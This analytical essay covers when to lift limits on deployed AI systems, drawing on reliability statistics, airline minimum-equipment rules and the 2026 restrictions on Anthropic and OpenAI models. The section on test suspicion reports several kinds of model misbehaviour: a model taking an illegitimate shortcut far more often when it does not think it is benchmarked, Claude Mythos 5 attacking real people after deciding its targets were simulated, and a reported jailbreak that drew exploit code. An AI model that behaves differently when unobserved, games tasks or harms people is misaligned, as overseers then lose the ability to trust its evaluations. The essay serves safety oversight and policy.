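For most AI systems whose throttles are lifted, an exchange rate of about eight to one probably gives the old record too much weight. That rate depends on the belief that the new setting is probably no worse than the old one, but lifting a throttle usually makes the setting worse. For example, an agent moved from read-only to full access gains the ability to delete a database, and a public release lets in criminals, most of whom a list of approved customers would keep out. The less reason there is to think the new setting is no worse, the less the old record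 can contribute.

A developer can sometimes make the limited period harder for the system than the period that follows. For example, it might invite skilled attackers to use its agent on fake accounts before ordinary customers use it on real ones. If the agent behaves safely under attack, the developer has some basis for expecting it to do no worse with ordinary customers.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed and left updates to future work. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they often have to use evidence from earlier models to judge new ones. A section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment (harmful tendencies that its tests have missed) unlikely in its newer ones. The report also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change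 suddenly with scale, which would make experience with smaller models a poor guide.

### What the logs record

A developer that wants to reuse its evidence also needs detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor for a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger, and some logs record that it failed but not in which way.

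Whether the log records the type of failure makes no difference to the calculation until the first failure, but can make a very large difference after it. In one example, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions and then failed once. If the log recorded the type of failure, an assessor needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as the calculation required without the type. Under weaker starting assumptions, an assessor who knew the type could never regain that confidence.

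The type of failure matters because an assessor may believe that a good monitor almost never misses a danger, in which case one missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the log entry is only "failure", the assessor can't tell that a danger was missed, so the monitor looks safer than it would with a detailed log. A log for an invoice agent would cause the same problem if it used "error" both for asking a clerk an unnecessary question and for paying a stranger.

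Salako and Muhammad also considered what happens if the monitor's decisions are not independent of each other. Worst-case confidence first rose as the clean run grew longer, and then fell. An unreliable monitor can have a very long clean run if conditions stay easy, so past a certain length the run may be better evidence of easy conditions than of a reliable monitor. A similar problem arises when an agent pays the same five suppliers for 60 days. The company would learn more from a shorter record that covered many suppliers.

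### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argued in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that expanding a fleet this way exposes road users to undue risk, whether the developer relies only on accident-free test driving or begins from the claim that the system is "probably perfect". He made the same objection to the phased release of software updates and to any other argument that such testing will demonstrate safety.

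Of the 1,000 imaginary agents, 80 are faulty. About 25 of these make a serious error in their first 3,000 actions, and about 46 more do so in the next 15,000. A company might knowingly accept this total risk of about 7%, but when the system is a car, much of the risk falls on pedestrians and other drivers who had no part in the decision.

The risk is much greater if the company was overconfident. Suppose only half of the agents are free of the fault. About 846 of the 1,000 would have a clean record after 60 days, so the company would probably see nothing wrong. It would calculate a 95% chance of getting through the next 15,000 actions without a serious error, when the true figure was about 66%.

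Koopman proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead of the amount of testing. Koopman and Wagner (2020) had already set out a similar but fuller approach in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. They accept that no developer can feasibly do enough testing to prove a self-driving car safe before release. They ask for as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practical, plus rigorous engineering, close monitoring after release, and a strong safety culture. The developer must have good evidence on the first day that the expected risk is acceptable, and must then work to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

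One of their reasons for distrusting clean miles is that there are many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are 1,000 different dangerous situations, each of which arises once in 100 million miles on average. After 100 million miles, the developer will have met only about 630 of them. Each of the other 370 is very unlikely on any one journey, but a car will meet one of them about every 270,000 miles.

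Koopman and Wagner therefore want developers to study near misses as well as accidents. An invoice agent that makes one serious error per 10,000 actions will average 0.3 serious errors in 3,000 actions. If near misses, such as a wrong payment that the bank rejects, are 100 times as common, the company can expect about 30 in the same 3,000 actions. Its engineers can then look for the causes and fix them before anyone loses money. Nolla's agreement rate is useful for the same reason, since a physician can disagree with a prescription that would have done no harm.

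This approach also has drawbacks. Koopman and Wagner acknowledge that a developer may expect an acceptable level of risk and turn out to be wrong after release. They also consider a strong safety culture essential. Recording near misses doesn't help if the developer ignores them, and it is difficult for an outsider to verify that a developer has a strong safety culture.

Bishop and colleagues concede much of the objection. Their method requires evidence of safety before operation begins, and it suits simple systems in controlled places or the early use of more complicated ones. A single accident destroys the confidence it has built up, and the method cannot calculate how to rebuild it. It also becomes inadequate once a product is so widely used that even a safe version would occasionally have an accident. Its most useful lesson for AI developers may be that a few months without accidents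 add little when the starting confidence is weak.

### When a model suspects a test

Statistical methods designed for cars assume that the software cannot tell whether it is being tested. A language model may work this out from its instructions or surroundings and act differently as a result. cheema distinguishes between *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test, and *evaluation invariance*, how far it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in one. A developer can still trust tests of an aware model if the model is also invariant.

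AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

This finding does not show that the model was hiding anything, because a model can mention that it may be in a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. The figure also comes from a test, so it does not measure how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If the model suspected one almost everywhere, its suspicion would not distinguish test behaviour from ordinary behaviour.

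The finding does weaken the evidence from a clean result. Suppose the model behaves well in 1,000 test cases. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of bad behaviour in cases like these. But if the model said it might be being tested in 960 of the 1,000 cases, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't say so, and 40 clean cases give an upper bound of 7.5%. Even that assumes that the model did not recognise those 40 cases as tests.

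There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or monitored. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, says AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored. Anthropic looked for signs of awareness inside its models during behavioural tests. It found, cheema reports, that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The figures do not show whether those choices were for better or worse.

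In a small study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside researcher peralice (2026) measured the effect directly by giving Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the main comparison used a single added line. If the effect is real, a developer that tested Fable 5.2 only with the added line would underestimate how often it cheats without the line by a factor of about five.

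A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model mentions in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

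Newer models behaved better when researchers repeated this scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Only better training would give much reason to expect the improvement to continue in ordinary use.

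Staged deployment has an advantage over laboratory tests because the customers and tasks are real. But a model can often tell that it is working under a limit. It may see that its access is read-only, or read in its instructions that a person approves every payment. If it takes more care for that reason, its clean record is evidence only of how it behaves under the limit. Suppose an agent makes no serious errors when it expects a review, but gets one payment in every 100 seriously wrong when it does not. Operating under review for longer would not reveal the problem, because the errors begin only when the agent stops expecting review.

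A company can look for this kind of dependence before it lifts a limit. It could keep reviewing every payment but mention the review in the agent's instructions for only half of them, chosen at random, and compare the two halves. The comparison works best for small, frequent lapses such as skipped checks. A serious error that occurs once in 10,000 payments would probably not appear in either half of the first 3,000.

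## Deciding when to lift a limit

A developer that releases a system under a limit eventually has to decide whether to loosen the limit. The decision usually comes when a set date passes, such as the end of a 30-day trial; when new evidence arrives, such as a test showing that engineers have repaired a fault; or when the developer comes under pressure because customers complain, a competitor launches something better or a government steps in.

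Of the reasons for lifting a limit, only evidence has much to do with the danger. If the invoice agent still has its fault on day 60, lifting its cap because 60 days have passed restores the full 95% chance of a serious error, so the cap has only delayed the risk. Lifting it because customers are impatient has the same effect. Customer pressure may be a worse reason than elapsed time, because customers often push for a higher cap when they have a new, untested use in mind.

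A date is a reasonable basis for lifting a limit when the danger passes on a known schedule. For example, if nearly everyone who uses a program installs security updates within 90 days, a developer might let its model discuss a repaired flaw in that program after 90 days. The developer is then using the date in place of evidence about updates, and it can check that evidence. Complaints can be evidence too, but mostly of how much a limit hinders users.

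A *release criterion* is a condition, stated in advance, for loosening or removing a throttle. Nolla's target of 95% agreement with physicians is part of one. Without a condition set in advance, a company that hoped for no serious errors in a trial and got two can easily persuade itself that two is a small number. The criterion also has to address the right danger, which California's condition for lifting the limit on Cruise's fleet did not do.

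### How airlines fly with broken equipment

An aircraft's certificate normally requires everything installed in it to work, but an airline can get approval for a *Minimum Equipment List*, which names the items that may be broken on a flight and the conditions that then apply. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives the example of an aircraft that can do without a landing light if it will not fly at night. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work, including obvious necessities such as wings and engines, which the list leaves out.

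Each item has a repair category, which sets how long the airline may put off the repair. The day someone records the fault does not count toward that time.

| Category | Time allowed | Deadline for a fault recorded on 26 January |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item, in days, flights or hours | Depends on the item |
| B | 3 days | End of 29 January |
| C | 10 days | End of 5 February |
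| D | 120 days | End of 26 May (25 May in a leap year) |

When the time runs out, the airline must stop flying the aircraft until it has repaired the item, unless it has an extension. In a staged deployment, limits are often loosened when the time runs out. For example, an AI agent may get more freedom after a 30-day trial, whether or not anyone has learned anything from the trial.

The conditions on the list also have to be specific. The FAA does not accept an entry that allows a broken item "provided procedures do not require its use". It does accept one that allows a broken distance-measuring instrument if the aircraft stays below about 24,000 feet. Some entries require a mechanic to do something before the flight, or the crew to follow a different procedure. An airline may make its list stricter than the master list for that type of aircraft, but not looser.

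An equivalent for AI would have to specify the same things. Suppose a company wants to use its invoice agent before anyone has tested whether the agent recognises forged invoices.

| Entry on an airline's list | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The broken item | Nobody has tested the agent on forged invoices |
| Conditions of flight | The agent may pay only existing suppliers, and at most $1,000 at a time |
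| Work for mechanics and crew | An engineer confirms that the bank enforces both rules, and a clerk reviews the payments each morning |
| Repair deadline | The company finishes the test within 30 days |
| What happens at the deadline | The agent stops making payments until the company has finished the test and dealt with the results |

The comparison works best for a specific gap like this one. An airline's list covers a few missing parts in a design that regulators have certified, but no regulator has certified even a fully working version of the invoice agent. A developer that does not know whether its model is trustworthy at all is closer to an airline with an uninspected wing, which no repair category covers. AI developers would also probably ask for extensions more often than airlines do, because mechanics know roughly how long it takes to replace a lamp, while nobody knows how long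 it will take to stop a new kind of jailbreak.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

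The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company therefore had to work out for itself what would satisfy the government.

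Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it on 26 June to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

| Model | Restriction began | Restriction ended | Reported grounds for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June for some US organisations, with wider access still under discussion on 30 June | Government approval, without reasons |
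| Fable 5 | 12 June | 30 June, with access back on 1 July | A new classifier, which government researchers had tested |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | Further government testing and meetings, though the White House denied giving permission |

#### What changed before Fable 5 came back

Anthropic said it had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

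People outside the company checked this evidence, but it concerns a single technique. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is also hard to see what danger the 18-day restriction prevented. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. One of those models is Claude Opus 4.8, to which Fable 5 passes any request the new classifier blocks. Anthropic's own evidence therefore suggests that the new classifier added little protection against what Amazon had demonstrated. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

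Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former head of security at Facebook, reached a similar view while Fable 5 was still offline. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw "any factual basis for this action". ABC News reports that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that any risk was also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. On that view, the restriction did not keep attackers from getting help, because they could get the same help elsewhere.

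The government had reason to worry about jailbreaks of Fable 5 in general. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. A jailbreak that worked across many tasks could have given the public much of that ability. But testers had failed to find one in thousands of hours of searching before the launch, and the Amazon technique was much narrower. The public evidence supported fixing the classifier more than withdrawing the model.

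#### How the limit on GPT-5.6 ended

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. An executive order of 2 June bars compulsory licensing and provides for voluntary government vetting of up to 30 days before a release. Quartz (2026) pointed out that a government-curated customer list went beyond that voluntary framework.

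Neither account of how the limit ended includes a result that GPT-5.6 had to achieve. If the official was right, OpenAI ended the limit on its own judgement. If Axios' source was right, the government ended it after tests, but the source did not say what counted as passing. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms the broad release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

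In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. Twenty trusted customers could teach it a good deal about false alarms in 13 days, but very little about how well the safeguards would stop criminals. To test for misuse, OpenAI relied more on hired testers and on automated attacks, which had used over 700,000 GPU-hours.

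OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step. It argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Still, without a published standard, a developer can't know what to fix, and everyone else can't judge whether the government lifted the limit too early or too late.

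#### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has since proposed a scale that could supply such a standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a way to score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools already offer
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
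- how easily other people can find or obtain the technique

The Amazon technique would score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same work. A government could announce that it will restrict a model only if a jailbreak scores above a certain level. It could also commit to lifting the restriction once independent testers find that a fix has brought the score back below that level. But the companies drafting the scale would be subject to it, so someone else should choose the level.

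### Anthropic's pause and its waiting period

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two limits the company had placed on its own models and proposed a third that would be set by law.

| Measure | What ends it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Better classifiers for detecting misuse | Release criterion, without a stated threshold |
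| Wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days | Clock |
| Proposed legal waiting period before the same use | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | Clock with a possible extension |

The pause comes closest to a proper release criterion. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" more capable models require, but he does not define that standard there. Anthropic could state one in terms it already uses, such as the hours skilled attackers need to find a universal jailbreak. Outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, could confirm that the classifiers had reached it, because Anthropic has given them access to its models much like an employee's.

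The 14-day wait applies to *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment to keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Anthropic can test the model during that time, but the commitment doesn't make the model's later use depend on the results. Häggström found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

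*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a longer wait set by law, in which a qualified agency could substantially extend the initial 60 to 90 days. This is better than a fixed wait because the agency can respond to bad news. But the limit still ends by default, so the developer may go ahead if the agency is short of staff or slow to decide. Under a rule like the airlines', the model would stay out of research until the developer had produced the required evidence.

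#### How much time a wait buys

A waiting period delays progress less than one might expect, because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

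Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland's estimates for other milestones are similar: a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These forecasts come from the same group's modelling and are very uncertain, but they suggest that a short wait is useful mainly for what people do during it.

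#### In defence of clocks

A fixed waiting period has one advantage over criteria, since people can't argue about whether 60 days have passed. Lifland thinks contested decisions about blocking a model are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to such caps but is more enthusiastic about blocking training and deployment until safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for building safer technology.

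A regulator could require both a minimum wait, such as 60 days, and a release criterion. A developer then could not lift the limit after a weekend of rushed tests or merely because the 60 days had passed.

#### The training delay

Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The delay is not a throttle, because it does not limit a system in use. Anthropic's current models remain available as before, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

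### Commercial and political pressure

Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends that the law require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap as a sign of pressure from investors to release new models quickly. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), he also wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks is a substantial delay.

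Pressure can lead a developer to change its criterion for lifting a limit, as well as its decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment among the features that many developers' policies share. Anthropic once pledged to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold and the company could not be certain of its safety. Semafor reported that Anthropic replaced this pledge with a more flexible approach, partly because an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers, not just one.

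If a competitor releases an equally capable model without restrictions, a limit on Anthropic's model may no longer prevent much harm, and a developer can reasonably act on that. Losing customers to the competitor puts pressure on the developer to lift the limit, but it isn't evidence about how much harm the limit prevents. Because the evidence and the pressure tend to come at the same time, the developer should ask whether lifting its limit would still add to the expected harm. It probably would if the competitor's model is weaker or has better safeguards.

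A company's share price does not always fall when it acts cautiously. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei's essay appeared, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that they jumped on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices also help attract staff, which pushes other companies to copy them. If so, a developer may gain something by publishing a demanding release criterion and keeping to it.

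### Limits that outlast their reason

A developer can also keep a limit for too long. Suppose lifting the invoice agent's cap would save the company $20,000 a month in clerks' time, but would cost it $300,000 in the first month if a certain fault remains. If the chance that the fault remains is 10%, lifting the cap has an expected cost of $30,000, so the company should keep the cap. If a test then reduces the chance to 5%, the expected cost falls to $15,000, and every further month under the cap loses the company $5,000 on average.

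The break-even chance is about 7%, and the company could adopt that figure in advance as its release criterion. The calculation would have to include losses to suppliers and other outsiders, who gain nothing from the time the clerks save.

A limit may also drive users to a less careful supplier. Suppose a model leads to 10 serious misuses per million requests without a limit and 5 with one, while a competitor's model leads to 50. If the limit drives a fifth of requests to the competitor, the combined rate is 14 per million, compared with 10 without the limit. The limit does more harm than good once more than about 11% of requests move.

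People who stay may find ways around the limit, as researchers would during a waiting period and as many Claude Code users did when they approved whole classes of commands in advance. The limit then no longer restrains them, though it still annoys careful users, and the developer may wrongly believe that the limit still protects it.

A limit that has lost its purpose is hard to notice, because there can be few recorded incidents whether the limit is working or nobody needs it. A developer can learn more by counting what the limit stops. If a classifier blocked 10,000 requests last month and reviewers find that 9,990 of a weaker model's answers to them would have been harmless and useful, the developer has grounds to narrow the classifier. A fixed date is also useful, provided that it triggers a review and doesn't lift the limit automatically. Airlines' repair deadlines guard against both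 lifting restrictions too early and keeping them too long, because the repair that keeps the aircraft flying also ends the restrictions on it.

### What the decision should record

Anthropic will face this decision when it ends its pause on general releases. A good record of the decision would let an outsider see why the company thought the limit was no longer necessary. The entries below are illustrative.

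| Entry | What Anthropic might record |
|---|---|
| The danger | Criminals using a new model for cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| The release criterion, and when the company set it | Expert attackers need at least 500 hours to find a universal jailbreak; set in December 2026 |
| The evidence | Results of attacks on the same classifiers that the public will use |
| Who checked it | An outside evaluator who had no part in building the classifiers |
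| What will change | The public gains access, while caps on volume stay the same |
| The cost of waiting | Work that customers and network defenders could not do |
| Who asked for the change | Customers, investors or officials, with their reasons |
| The next review | A date that falls within the confidence horizon |
| What would bring the limit back | A universal jailbreak in public use, with a named person who can restore the limit within an hour |

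If the company changed its criterion during the pause, the record should give the old version and the reason for the change. Lowering it from 500 hours to 200 might be justified if, for example, the company has learned to detect attackers sooner, but readers should be able to distinguish that from a change made to meet a launch date.

The last entry is easiest to settle before the limit goes, while no customer yet depends on the unrestricted model.
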